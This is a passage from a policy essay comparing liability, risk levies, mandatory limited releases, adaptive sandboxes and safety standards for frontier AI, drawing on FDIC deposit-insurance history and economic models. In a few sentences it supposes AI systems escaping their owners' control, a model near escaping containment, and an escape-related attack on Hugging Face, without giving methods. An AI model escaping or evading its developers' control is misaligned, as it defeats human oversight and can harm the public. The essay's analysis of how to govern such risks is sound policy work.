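The United States has charged banks according to their risk for more than 30 years. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors when a bank fails, from a fund that banks pay into. Before that, every bank paid the same rate for almost 60 years, so a bank could take more risk and leave the others with most of the cost.

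In 1993 the FDIC began to sort banks into nine classes to set their deposit insurance premiums. The classes combined three levels of capital, which absorbs a bank's losses, with three levels of concern among the bank's inspectors. In 2007 the FDIC merged the nine classes into four. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) compares the premiums with how often banks failed.

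| | Safest class | Riskiest class |
|---|---|---|
| Premium, 1993–95 | 23 basis points | 31 basis points |
| Banks failing within five years, 1985–2000 data | 0.77% | 28.84% |
| Premium, 2007–08 | 5 to 7 basis points | 43 basis points |
| Banks failing within five years, 2007–12 data | 0.51% to 4.57%, by quarter of the class | 60.60% |

The FDIC was good at ranking banks by risk but charged the risky ones far too little. In its first risk-based system, banks in the riskiest class were about 37 times as likely to fail as those in the safest, yet their rate was only about a third higher. The FDIC needed a lot of money to rebuild its fund, and most of it had to come from healthy banks because there were so many of them. It also feared that charging weak banks in full for their risk would make them fail.

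An AI levy would face the second problem in a milder form, because a developer bankrupted by the levy would have no depositors for the public to repay. But a struggling developer might cut its safety staff to pay the levy, and politicians might prefer a lower rate to losing a national company.

Congress weakened the bank premiums further in 1996, when it barred the FDIC from charging banks in the safest class once the fund had reached 1.25% of insured deposits. About 95% of banks paid nothing for roughly ten years, including more than 1,100 new banks that had never paid a premium. Lawmakers could weaken an AI levy in the same way after a few years without a disaster.

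Deposit insurance premiums changed how banks behaved. *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard* (Shoukry, 2020) uses an accident of timing in the 1990s, when the FDIC ran one fund mainly for banks and another mainly for savings institutions. The bank fund reached its target first, so for six quarters from mid-1995 its members paid much lower premiums than similar institutions in the other fund. They also had more to gain from being safe, because the gap between the lowest and highest rates was 27 basis points in the bank fund and 8 in the other.

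Shoukry found that risky institutions with more to gain from becoming safer were more likely to do so, and safe ones with more to lose were more likely to stay safe. But institutions facing higher premiums also avoided them by replacing deposits worth about 1.2% of their liabilities with borrowing that carried no premium. They also held less cash and lent more. Some institutions with deposits in both funds used a loophole to move deposits into the cheaper one.

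Congress widened the base for deposit insurance premiums in 2010 to cover roughly all of a bank's liabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deposit Insurance and the Failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*. AI developers could change their behaviour much faster than Congress changed the base, for example by shifting compute from training models to answering questions with them.

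Few banks failed in the years before 2006, so the FDIC used inspectors' downgrades to estimate which healthy banks were riskier. An AI regulator would have no record of catastrophes, so it could similarly use near misses and failed safety tests. The FDIC also left banks' reserves for bad loans out of its formula, because charging for them would have encouraged banks to set aside less. For the same reason, an AI levy shouldn't rise just because a developer reports a problem it could have hidden.

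The FDIC's latest proposal would also let large banks reduce their rate by up to one basis point if they take steps that would make their failure easier to manage (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). AI developers could likewise pay less if they showed that they could shut down a dangerous model quickly or gave assessors better access.

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows how risk classes can fail. According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, inspectors rated the bank satisfactory or strong on every measure from 2017 through 2021, and rated its liquidity strong even though more than 90% of its deposits were uninsured. They downgraded its management and overall ratings less than eight months before it failed. Kupiec (2023) told senators that the FDIC was very unlikely to have charged the bank close to the right premium, because the FDIC's formula didn't seem to cover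 the risks that made the bank fail.

After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed, the FDIC charged other banks a special assessment, which it expected to recover about $16.7 billion, according to Orrick's *FDIC approves interim final rule on collection of special assessment* (2025). The FDIC could correct its mistake because the rest of the industry was still able to pay, but a large enough AI catastrophe might leave no one to charge.

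### Measuring the danger and keeping up with it

Banks publish standard accounts, and the FDIC has hundreds of failures to learn from. AI regulators have much less information, which is why Weil prefers liability to a levy. Economists also disagree about the damage from a tonne of carbon, but a government can choose one figure and apply it to every tonne, whereas an AI levy needs a separate figure for each model.

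A risk levy can work even if the estimates of harm are somewhat wrong. In the example with two models, it gives the right result, stopping A but not B, as long as the government charges between 75% and 250% of the true expected harm. Below that range A is released too, and above it B is also stopped. If the estimates are ten times too low, the levies are $40 million and $4 million, and both developers release their models, as they would have without a levy. If the estimates are ten times too high, neither developer releases its model.

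A government could probably estimate the expected harm from fraud or routine hacking accurately enough to set a levy, using crime statistics and insurance claims. For a pandemic or loss of control, it seems quite possible that the estimate would be wrong by a factor of ten. Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of such catastrophes "inherently speculative".

Weil accepts that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of that risk. A jury estimates the risk after a system has failed, when there is better evidence. But a levy doesn't have to wait for a failure, and the government can correct the rate as it learns more.

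Those corrections may come too late. Suppose assessors put a model's expected harm at $40 million a year in January, and at the start of March someone finds a way to use the model that raises the figure to $400 million. If the next review is the following January, the developer underpays by $300 million over those ten months. The government could demand more money as soon as it learned of the danger, but that wouldn't help if the developer had already published the weights.

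Zvi argues that a tax is no use against a rapid rise in AI capabilities. AI can develop far faster than tax authorities can act, and they can't collect from a system that has escaped its owners. A tax on use is also hard to enforce when companies run their own models internally or move to countries that refuse to collect it. Zvi finds a tax on training runs more practical, since large runs are easier to detect and officials can ask whether the developer of any model in use has paid.

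If developers have to pay a levy before they train or release a model, officials don't have to try to collect the money after a system has escaped. But a levy charged before training relies on a forecast of what the model will be able to do. The levy also doesn't limit how dangerous a model can be. Suppose a new model would earn $5 billion and assessors estimate its expected harm at $4 billion. The developer pays the levy and releases it. If the true figure is $40 billion, society suffers a net loss of $35 billion even though the developer complied with the law.

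## When developers and regulators disagree about the danger

That levy failed because the assessors underestimated the harm. The developer usually has its own estimate, and if the two differ, the best instrument depends on why they differ.

### Why the estimates differ

The developer may know something the regulator doesn't. For example, its engineers might have watched the model write a working computer worm in a test and told nobody outside the company. Liability suits this case because a developer that has to pay for harm acts on everything it knows, including what it keeps secret. A regulator has to set a levy or a limit without the test result, and asking the developer for it may not help. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a model by Callander and Li (2024) in which competition makes it harder for a regulator to get reliable information from firms.

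Sometimes neither the developer nor the regulator knows how dangerous a new model is. For example, it may be impossible to say how criminals will use it until they have it. This is a good reason to start with a small release, but not necessarily a reason for the regulator to require one. If the developer shares society's beliefs about the danger and can pay for any harm, liability already leads it to run a trial of the right size.

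The two sides may also sincerely disagree about the same evidence. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about the threat from AI, while fellow Turing Award winners Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton think the fears are overblown. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a survey of experts and forecasters on extreme AI risks in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differed by a factor of about 100. Liability works badly here because damages deter a developer only to the extent that it expects to pay them, whereas a levy or mandate is based on the regulator's estimate of the danger.

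A developer that calls its model safe may be hiding a bad test result, or it may believe what it says, and an outsider can't easily tell which. A duty to publish test results would help only in the first case.

### A model of trial and approval

The May 2026 version of Guerreiro and colleagues' model focuses on sincere disagreement. In the first period, the short run, the developer decides how many licences to sell for its AI system, and those sales may reveal how harmful the system is. In the second period, the long run, the developer either releases the system to everyone or withdraws it.

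Society expects each extra user to do harm *e*ₛ to each household, and the developer, who is at least as optimistic, expects *e*ᵈ. There are *N* households, a licence is worth *v* to a customer, and χ is the developer's own exposure to the harm. The earlier conditions for a full release become *v* ≥ (*N* + χ)*e*ₛ for a planner who learns nothing new and *v* ≥ χ*e*ᵈ for an unregulated developer. The developer still ignores most of the harm and now also expects less of it.

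If a full release looks too risky, a trial can still be worthwhile. A trial with μ users has a chance of (μ/κ)^α of producing information, where κ is the number of users that makes this certain. The exponent α is between 0 and 1, so the first few users teach more than later ones. The best trial has

μ = κ(αΛ*N*/κ)^(1/(1−α))

users, up to a maximum of κ. Here Λ is the benefit of information divided by its cost. The benefit is what each licence is expected to gain in the second period if everyone knows the trial's result, and the cost is the expected loss on each licence sold during the trial. If one period matters more than the other, Λ also includes their relative weights.

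Suppose a million households could each buy a licence worth $10 a year. The AI model is either harmless or does $20 of harm to outsiders per licence each year. Society thinks there is a 60% chance that the model is harmful, so it expects $12 of harm per licence each year. The developer thinks the chance is 20% and expects $4. The developer suffers none of the harm, both years count equally, and α is 0.2. Only a release to all million households is certain to reveal whether the model is harmful.

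Society expects to lose $2 on each licence in a trial. It also sees a 40% chance of learning that the AI model is harmless and gaining $10 a licence in the second year, which makes the information worth $4. Λ is therefore 2, and the best trial has 318,000 users. With these invented figures, the rules compare as follows over the two years:

| Rule | Users in the first year | Chance of learning the truth | Expected gain, on society's beliefs | Expected gain, on the developer's beliefs |
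|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1,000,000 | 100% | −$4.0m | $12.0m |
| Liability for actual harm | 1,000,000 | 100% | $2.0m | $14.0m |
| Levy on expected harm | 757,000 | 95% | $2.3m | $12.1m |
| Limited release, then approval | 318,000 | 80% | $2.5m | $8.3m |

### Liability, levies and mandatory trials

Under liability, the developer expects to earn $10 and pay $4 in damages on each licence, so it sells to everyone at once. Society expects to lose $2 million in the first year. In the model, the developer overestimates the social value of each licence by the difference between the two estimates of harm, which is $8 here. If the two estimates were the same, liability would give the best outcome. Even when they differ, liability does much better than no rule, because the developer withdraws the AI model once everyone knows it is harmful.

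A court could triple the damages so that this developer expected to pay $12, but the court would have to know that the developer had underestimated the danger by a factor of three. No multiple would deter a developer that expected no harm.

A levy of $12 stops the full release because the developer would lose $2 on every sale. The developer may still sell some licences at a loss as a trial to learn whether the AI model is harmless. If the trial shows that it is, the regulator will drop the levy in the second year, and the developer thinks this is 80% likely. It therefore values the information at $8 a licence, twice as much as society does, and runs a trial with 757,000 users instead of 318,000.

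Pigouvian taxes fail to achieve the first best, as the paper's abstract states, but only because the trial is the wrong size. In the second year, a tax can lead to the right release decision whatever the developer believes. The regulator sets the tax to zero if the AI model is worth releasing and takes all the revenue if it isn't.

A regulator that knew the developer's beliefs could correct this too. Charging $14 per licence during the trial would make this developer choose 318,000 users. A developer that shared society's beliefs would choose 318,000 at $12, but only 134,000 at $14. The regulator can't learn a developer's beliefs by asking, because every developer would claim to share society's beliefs to pay the lower rate. With a single rate, the best it can do is suit the average developer. Gans found that a tax on expected harm was enough, but Gans's model leaves out private differences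 in belief.

With a mandatory limited release, the regulator reaches the first best without knowing what the developer believes. It allows 318,000 licences in the first year, then approves or withdraws the AI model based on the results. Every developer sells up to the limit, because it would otherwise have chosen a larger release. Unlike in Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities, the advantage of fixing a quantity here doesn't come from uncertainty about costs.

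The regulator still has to judge how quickly a trial produces information. In the example, a limit of 100,000 users would do slightly better than the levy, but a limit of 50,000 would do worse.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Guerreiro and colleagues judge every policy by the planner's beliefs. If the developer is right about the harm, the ranking changes completely, as the last column of the table shows. The mandatory trial then does $5.7 million worse than liability, whereas on society's beliefs it does only about $0.5 million better. If better evidence would have put expected harm below about $11.30, liability would have done better than a trial limit designed for $12, so a small error is enough to reverse the ranking.

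A regulator still need not meet every developer's estimate halfway, since a company's beliefs about its own product may reflect what it wants to be true. But the model shows only how to carry out the regulator's judgement once we have decided to rely on it, not whose estimate is better.

The model also assumes that no developer is more worried about harm than society is. A developer that saw an 80% chance of harm would expect to pay $16 in damages per licence, and under liability it would run a trial with only 34,000 users. Liability makes such a developer too cautious, and a maximum number of users would not change that.

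The paper's result counts against linear taxes, which charge the same amount for each licence, but not against every possible tax. An appendix describes a tax that works as well as the mandate. It charges nothing if the developer sells the right number of licences, and takes all the developer's revenue, or more, for any other number. This is a mandate in the form of a tax, much as Kaplow and Shavell regard a fixed quantity as a crude schedule of charges.

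Release is also reversible in the main model, which helps explain why liability works so well in the example. If nobody could withdraw the AI model after the first year, releasing it to everyone would cost society an expected $4 million over the two years. The paper treats irreversible release as a special case in which the second period doesn't count. The best policy is then to allow only AI models whose benefits exceed their expected harm. In the example, a $12 levy would have the same effect as a ban, because the developer would lose money on every licence and would have no later decision in which to use what it learned.

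The levy works only if the developer can pay more than it earns from the AI model. In the paper's second appendix, a developer's payments in each period can't exceed its sales revenue, so liability fails even though everyone holds the same beliefs. In the example, a developer that agreed with society would earn $10 a licence and have a 60% chance of losing it, but couldn't lose more. It would expect to pay only $6 a licence, so it would release the model to everyone.

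A levy still leads to the right release decision in the second year, since revenue is too small to cover expected harm only when the AI model isn't worth releasing anyway. But it makes trials too large. If the levy is $12 on a $10 licence and the developer has no other income, the regulator can collect only $10. A trial would then cost the developer nothing, so the developer would extend it to all one million households. This problem matters less for a large company that can pay the levy out of other income. A limit on the number of users doesn't depend on the developer's ability to pay.

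A trial may also miss the worst risks. If one user in a million would try to make a biological weapon, a trial with 318,000 users has only a 27% chance of including such a person. Guerreiro and colleagues mention red-teaming, in which a developer hires experts to look for vulnerabilities, but leave it out of the model for simplicity. Red-teaming would probably reveal more about rare misuse than adding ordinary users to the trial would. Some harms may also appear only after the trial ends, though the model allows for some uncertainty to remain at that point.

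### Limits that move as the regulator learns

AI developers build one model after another, and the knowledge they gain is hard to undo, so a single trial followed by a single decision is a simplification. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, revised November 2025) studies a firm that can advance a technology but never reverse it. The firm and the regulator start with the same beliefs, but the firm learns more as it goes, and the regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or might learn next. The firm is also more willing to take risks than society is.

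Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that does best in the worst case, whatever the firm might learn and however much its preferences differ from society's. They recommend an "adaptive sandbox", in which the firm can go further without paying extra tax, up to a hard limit. The regulator raises the limit when it becomes more confident that the technology is safe and lowers it when it becomes less confident.

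Charging no extra tax below the limit keeps the firm's response to bad news useful. The firm tolerates more risk than society does, so any news bad enough to make it stop would make society want to stop too. A poorly designed tax might make the firm stop when society would prefer it to continue.

The limit protects against what the paper calls weak optimism. Suppose a developer will train a larger model as long as it thinks there is less than a 70% chance that the technology is dangerous, while society would want that chance to be below 50%. The developer's estimate starts at 65% and falls to 62%, then 58%, then 55%, as each larger model causes no disaster. At every step, the developer keeps going although society would have wanted it to stop.

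A flat tax doesn't solve this. The developer needs more reassurance before continuing, but in the worst case a longer run without disasters provides that reassurance. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that society's losses can grow without limit under a flat tax or no regulation. A tax that rises steeply enough also prevents unlimited losses, so the problem is again specific to flat taxes.

Planning for the worst case is a demanding standard, and Koh and Sanguanmoo concede that it often isn't a good guide to policy. They defend it here because weak optimism seems a natural result when harm is rare and extreme. Their rules also can't depend on whether harm actually happens, so they exclude liability. In an appendix to the 2024 version, they find that limited payments after harm reduce the problem but don't remove it.

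The adaptive sandbox also has a political advantage, because a later regulator never has a reason to abandon it, whatever has happened so far. A regulator would be tempted to change other rules that do equally well in the worst case, and a firm that expected this might slow down or speed up to influence the next rule. However, the sandbox's limit moves only as fast as the regulator learns, so an agency without the staff to understand new models could hold back a safe technology for years.

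*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning that comes with time to learning through use. The best worst-case rule is then a limit on how much a technology can grow in each period, which the regulator again adjusts as it learns. For example, a limit might let the largest training run double each year. Its compute would then be four times as large after two years, compared with about 21 times at the growth rate Epoch AI assumes. A developer could choose to go more slowly, and the paper shows that society would do at least as well if it did. Slower growth also leaves more time to develop vaccines, laws and better safety methods.

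The paper doesn't say where the limit should be or who should enforce it. It also calls the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments premature, partly because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. This reasoning is uncomfortably close to the weak optimism that the earlier paper warns about. The following month, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

### Sandboxes in practice

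Both teams of economists present their results as support for the kind of regulatory sandbox that financial regulators already run. But existing sandboxes mostly relax the rules, while the mandatory trial in the model restricts a developer that could otherwise release its product to everyone. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, describes a typical sandbox as a limited launch in which selected firms face fewer rules and less risk of enforcement, which is why firms apply to join. The model's recommendation is closer to the approval process for new medicines, which companies can't sell until trials have satisfied a regulator.

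The evidence on financial sandboxes is limited. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced the first one in 2015, and governments had started about 100 by 2023. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that British firms in the sandbox raised more capital and were more innovative, but warned that this didn't prove sandboxes benefit society as a whole. Investors may have treated admission as a sign of the regulator's approval. Allen points out that such studies don't measure whether regulators learned anything useful or whether consumers benefited.

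Regulators may learn less than the economic models assume, because the firms that join aren't typical of the industry. Working closely with a few companies also makes it easier for them to influence the regulator. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge regulatory capture as a significant risk but leave it out of their model. Capture could be especially damaging to their policy, because the policy is only beneficial if the regulator is willing to refuse approval after a bad trial. A captured regulator would still impose the cost of a trial but would approve the AI model even if the results were bad.

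Cross-border trials are even harder. An international network of financial regulators received 38 applications for its first joint sandbox in 2020. Nine firms passed the assessment and two reached live testing, according to Allen, and there has been no second round.

Guerreiro and colleagues see Europe's AI Act as closer to their recommended policy and America's reliance on liability as better suited to a world where developers know more than regulators. This slightly overstates the Act's similarity to their policy. The original Act required every member state to set up or join an AI sandbox by August 2026, but it doesn't require developers of the most powerful models to use one before release.

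### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

Guerreiro and colleagues see Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, as a way to learn about risks before wider deployment.

Anthropic gave a different main reason at the time. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. The release therefore gave time to reduce the harm as well as measure it, which fits *Technology Speed Limits* better than a model in which a trial only provides information. The release also allowed some learning. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic expected the findings to inform its later models.

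About 150 organisations had received the preview by June, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). In the economic model, users are interchangeable, and adding more of them increases both information and harm. Anthropic chose the preview's users because they were unlikely to misuse it. This kept the harm low, but watching defenders find software flaws provides little evidence about how often criminals would try to exploit them.

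The next step also differed from the model's choice between approval and withdrawal. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two versions of one AI model. Anyone could use Fable 5, but a weaker model answered requests on some risky topics. Anthropic set these safeguards cautiously and expected them to affect fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards removed, went to a small group of security and infrastructure organisations through Glasswing, in collaboration with the US government. By the end of November, verified public-sector security teams could use its successor, Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

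This is probably a better outcome than a full release or a complete withdrawal, and a regulator that could only set the number of users could not have produced it. But Anthropic decided for itself who could take part, how long the restriction lasted and which safeguards were good enough. The example shows that a developer worried about its own model may hold it back voluntarily. A mandatory trial is meant for a developer that has a similar model but expects much less harm from it, and would have sold it to everyone in April.

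## Using thresholds, liability and levies together

A limit on users restrains a developer that is too optimistic about its model, while liability works better on one that knows more than the regulator. A government often can't tell which kind of developer it is dealing with, so it may want to use both instruments. But one instrument can weaken another, for example if meeting a safety standard protects a developer from lawsuits.

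### A low standard with liability above it

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) studies firms that differ in how much harm they could do. Each firm knows its own risk, but the regulator knows only how risk varies across the industry, so it has to set the same standard for every firm. Liability lets each firm respond to its own risk, but a firm takes too little care if victims might not sue or if it couldn't pay for all the harm.

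Suppose three AI developers would cause expected harm of $30 million, $80 million and $300 million if they took no precautions. Basic care costs $20 million and halves the harm. Advanced care costs $60 million and cuts the harm by 90%. Developers pay damages for 40% of the harm they cause.

| Rule | Developer A ($30m) | Developer B ($80m) | Developer C ($300m) | Care plus remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
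| Best uniform standard | Advanced | Advanced | Advanced | $221m |
| Liability alone | None | None | Advanced | $200m |
| Basic standard plus liability | Basic | Basic | Advanced | $185m |
| First best | None | Basic | Advanced | $180m |

Because C is so dangerous, a regulator acting alone has to require advanced care, even though it is a waste of money for A and B. If the regulator required only basic care, C would still cause $150 million of harm and the total would be $265 million.

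Liability leads C to take advanced care, because C expects to pay $120 million in damages without care and only $12 million with advanced care. It doesn't lead B to take basic care, because B would spend $20 million to save $16 million in damages. Adding a basic standard corrects B's choice, but it also makes A spend $20 million to prevent $15 million of harm.

The standard can be lower here because C will exceed it anyway, so the regulator needs to consider only A and B. Their combined cost to society is lowest with basic care, at $95 million, compared with $110 million with no care and $131 million with advanced care.

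Shavell's general model works the same way. Without a standard, a developer chooses the safeguard level *q* that minimises

*C(q)* + *p(q)* × *r* × min(*h*, *y*)

where *r* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is the most the developer can pay. Society would want it to minimise *C(q)* + *p(q)h*. If the government adds a minimum level *s*, each developer chooses whichever is higher, *s* or the level it would have chosen anyway. At the best minimum, one more unit of safeguards costs as much as the harm it averts, averaged over only the developers that the minimum forces to do more. These are the less dangerous ones, so the standard is lower than a regulator would set without liability.

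In Shavell's own example, firms could each do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm in an accident. A regulator acting alone would make every firm spend about $86 on care. With liability as well, the best minimum depends on how strong liability is:

| Firms' assets | Chance that victims sue | Best minimum spending | Firms that the minimum affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm |
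| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that could do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86 | All |

In the last row, liability is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard, so it adds nothing. The same would happen with the three AI developers if they paid for less than a third of the harm. C would then stop at basic care, and the regulator would do best to require advanced care from everyone. The 15% payment rate suggested earlier for AI harm is well below a third. If the developers paid for more than half of the harm, B would take basic care without a standard, and liability alone would achieve the first-best outcome.

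A standard can also correct firms' mistakes about risk. Shavell considers a regulator that knows about a danger common to all firms. In the case with the strongest liability, firms expect this danger to add $10,000 to the harm from an accident. The best minimum standard is $70 if they are right and $81 if the true figure is $20,000. If the true figure is zero, the regulator should set no minimum, because firms are already careful enough. An AI regulator might similarly know from intelligence reports that criminals are more interested in a certain kind of model than its developers realise.

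### When the combination doesn't help

In *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Schmitz (2000) objects that Shavell's result depends on courts making the same mistake every time. If developers pay for only 40% of the harm, courts could multiply damages by 2.5. All three developers would then make the right choice, and adding a standard would only make A overspend. Schmitz proves that if courts adjust damages in this way and all firms are equally wealthy, using both instruments is never better than using the right one alone.

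American courts can't easily make this adjustment for AI, because punitive damages are limited and no one knows much about the right multiple. But Schmitz also finds that combining the two can help even when courts make no mistakes, because some firms are richer than others. Suppose courts do multiply damages, but B is a start-up that can pay only 40% of what it would owe. A and C choose correctly, B takes no precautions, and the total is $200 million again. A basic standard for all three reduces it to $185 million.

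A basic standard for B alone would do better still and reach the first best of $180 million. Schmitz considers standards that depend on wealth, but notes that treating rich and poor differently might be unacceptable. Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois take the opposite approach and place the strictest duties on the developers best able to pay damages. This makes sense if large developers create much more risk, or if the harm would be too great even for them to pay, but it is harder to justify for moderate harms.

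*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) gives another reason to combine the instruments. Under negligence, a developer may not know how much care a court will demand. If it is very unsure, it tends to take too little care. If it is only slightly unsure, it tends to take too much, because a little extra care greatly reduces its chance of having to pay for all the harm it causes. A minimum standard helps when developers are very unsure and makes things worse when they are only slightly unsure. The paper's example of high uncertainty is genetic engineering, and its example of low uncertainty is car accidents. Frontier AI is probably more like genetic engineering was in 1987.

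Suppose C faces a negligence rule and every victim sues. C thinks there is a 60% chance that a court would require no precautions, a 15% chance that it would require basic care and a 25% chance that it would require advanced care. With basic care, C would spend $20 million on precautions and expect to pay a quarter of the remaining $150 million of harm, for a total of $57.5 million. Advanced care would cost $60 million, so C chooses basic care.

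Now the government makes basic care compulsory, and C concludes that every court will require at least that much. The chance that a court would require advanced care rises from 25% to 62.5%. Basic care would now cost C about $114 million in total, so C chooses advanced care.

This works only if C thinks that courts might still require more care than the law does. If C expects courts to accept compliance as reasonable care, it will take only basic care. Schmitz adds that the regulator in this model already knows the right level of care and could require it. The model therefore shows how a standard can improve liability, but not why we need liability.

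### Adding a price

A government can also set a standard and let developers pay to fall short of it. Pollution regulators do this when they issue a limited number of permits but sell extra ones at a fixed price, an arrangement known as a safety valve. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) showed that the best combination of permits and a tax can't do worse than either alone. *A Safety Valve for Emissions Trading* (Stranlund, 2009) explains that this is because permits alone and a tax alone are special cases of the combination.

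In the earlier example with the steeper harm curve, the next unit of safeguards at the target is equally likely to cost $12 million or $8 million. A fixed level loses an average of $0.25 million compared with the ideal, and a fixed price loses an average of $2.25 million. The government could instead require a quarter of a unit more than the target but let the developer pay $11.5 million for each missing unit. If safeguards are cheap, the developer meets the requirement in full. If they are expensive, it falls short by half a unit and pays $5.75 million. The developer's choice is ideal in either case, so the loss is zero. With more than two possible costs, some loss would usually remain.

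The requirement is stricter than the best fixed level, and the charge is higher than the best fixed price of $10 million. Stranlund finds that both are generally true when the harm curve slopes. The charge should be higher when the curve is steeper, so that firms pay to fall short of the requirement less often. Letting AI firms pay to fall short seems reasonable for filters against ordinary fraud, but it would be a bad idea for containment if tests showed that a model was close to escaping control.

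Permit trading needs more companies than frontier AI has. *Emissions Taxes and Abatement Regulation under Uncertainty* (Christiansen and Smith, 2013) instead combines a tax with a required technology for cases where trading isn't possible. Firms in its model choose how clean their equipment is before they know what their product will sell for, then decide how much to produce. A single tax rate can't guide both decisions well. An AI developer similarly has to build much of its security and monitoring before it knows how popular a model will be. The government could require those safeguards and use a levy on each user to limit the remaining harm.

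Combining a levy with liability risks charging developers twice for the same harm. If the three developers paid a levy on all their expected harm plus damages for 40% of it, A would buy basic care it didn't need and B would buy advanced care instead of basic. The total would be $193 million. A levy on only the 60% of harm not covered by damages would give the first best. The government would need to estimate both the harm and the share covered by damages, and reduce the levy as liability law improved.

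### Strict liability above a threshold

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states from July 2026, uses a threshold to decide who is strictly liable. It would apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations in a training run and control a general model capable of catastrophic harm. A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage can be added together over 12 months to reach their respective thresholds.

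Supporters argue that a few companies profit from an activity that reasonable care can't make safe, and that no victim could absorb the losses. The institute also says that developers use contracts to pass liability to business customers who can do little to test the models. The bill would cancel such contract terms and exempt those customers from its strict liability.

In this bill, the threshold and liability mostly complement each other. The bill declares frontier AI abnormally dangerous, so courts wouldn't have to decide whether it is. Nobody would have to predict which models are dangerous either, because a court would apply the capability test after a catastrophe, when there is evidence of what the model can do.

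If a small company distils a dangerous model from a larger one, the bill would hold the larger model's developer liable, unless that developer's contribution was too remote. This would give leading developers a reason to stop others from copying their models, but the smaller company would be subject only to ordinary law. A developer that publishes its model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the following five years.

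The harm threshold works less well with liability, because it reserves strict liability for the accidents that developers are least able to pay for. The developer in the pandemic example still wouldn't buy the safeguards. The bill doesn't require insurance or minimum assets, though it leaves state agencies free to regulate. Strict liability for catastrophes would work much better alongside a rule requiring the safeguards.

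### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes almost the reverse. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to take part. Victims could not sue a certified developer in tort for harm its users caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection wouldn't cover a model that escapes from the developer's own computers, so OpenAI could still have been sued over the Hugging Face attack.

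Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone network. Nobody can sue a phone company because a fraudster used its lines, and people will use AI for an even wider range of activities. Ball also argues that lawsuits tend to target the richest company rather than the one most responsible for the harm, and that juries without technical knowledge would set the first safety standards. Only about half the money from tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

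*Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) offers some theoretical support for using regulation and liability together. In its model, both regulators and judges make mistakes, and adding regulation to litigation can benefit society by encouraging firms to be more active. If an activity is valuable enough, it can be best to protect firms completely from liability once the regulator has cleared them.

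But protection from lawsuits removes the reason for a developer to do more than the standard requires. Suppose all the harm in the example with three developers comes from misuse, and a certificate requires basic care. Without a certificate, C spends $60 million on advanced care and expects to pay $12 million in damages. With one, it could spend $20 million on basic care and pay no damages. B would also seek a certificate, which would improve its care, but A would not. The total would be $260 million, compared with $200 million under liability alone.

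Requiring advanced care wouldn't help much either. Only C would find the certificate worth buying, and C would have taken advanced care anyway. The total would still be $200 million, and C's victims would lose their compensation.

The proposal works if auditors can match the standard to each developer's risk. If they required basic care from B and advanced care from C, both developers would apply and the result would be the first best. Ball expects specialised private bodies to know more about developers than a government agency would, and wants several of them to compete. But developers would choose their own auditors, and C would save $40 million by finding one that required only basic care.

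Ball answers that the government could revoke a lax auditor's licence, which would end protection for all its clients. Without protection, C would expect to pay $60 million in damages at basic care. It would therefore still choose the lax auditor unless it thought it had at least a two-in-three chance of losing protection. That seems hard to achieve for an agency that may act only after a serious accident.

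Ball also considers limiting full protection to harms below a certain size, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that, the developer would have either no protection or a presumption that it took reasonable care, which victims could try to disprove. This would preserve some of C's incentive to do more than the standard requires.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) adds that protection could encourage companies to be open about their practices, since their disclosures couldn't be used against them. This would ease Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits punish developers for recording what they find. Haykel also discusses funds that compensate victims without proof of fault, and wants policymakers to explore combining all these approaches. A levy on certified developers could pay for such a fund, much as a tax on each dose pays for the vaccine scheme. A flat levy wouldn't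 reward safer developers, but victims would receive some money.

### Compliance as a defence or as evidence

A court could treat a developer's compliance with a safety law as a complete defence, as creating a presumption of reasonable care, or as one piece of evidence among others. Shavell notes that American law generally doesn't treat compliance as a complete defence, which fits a model where standards are minimums. Ball points out that many states have moved towards protecting companies that comply with federal standards.

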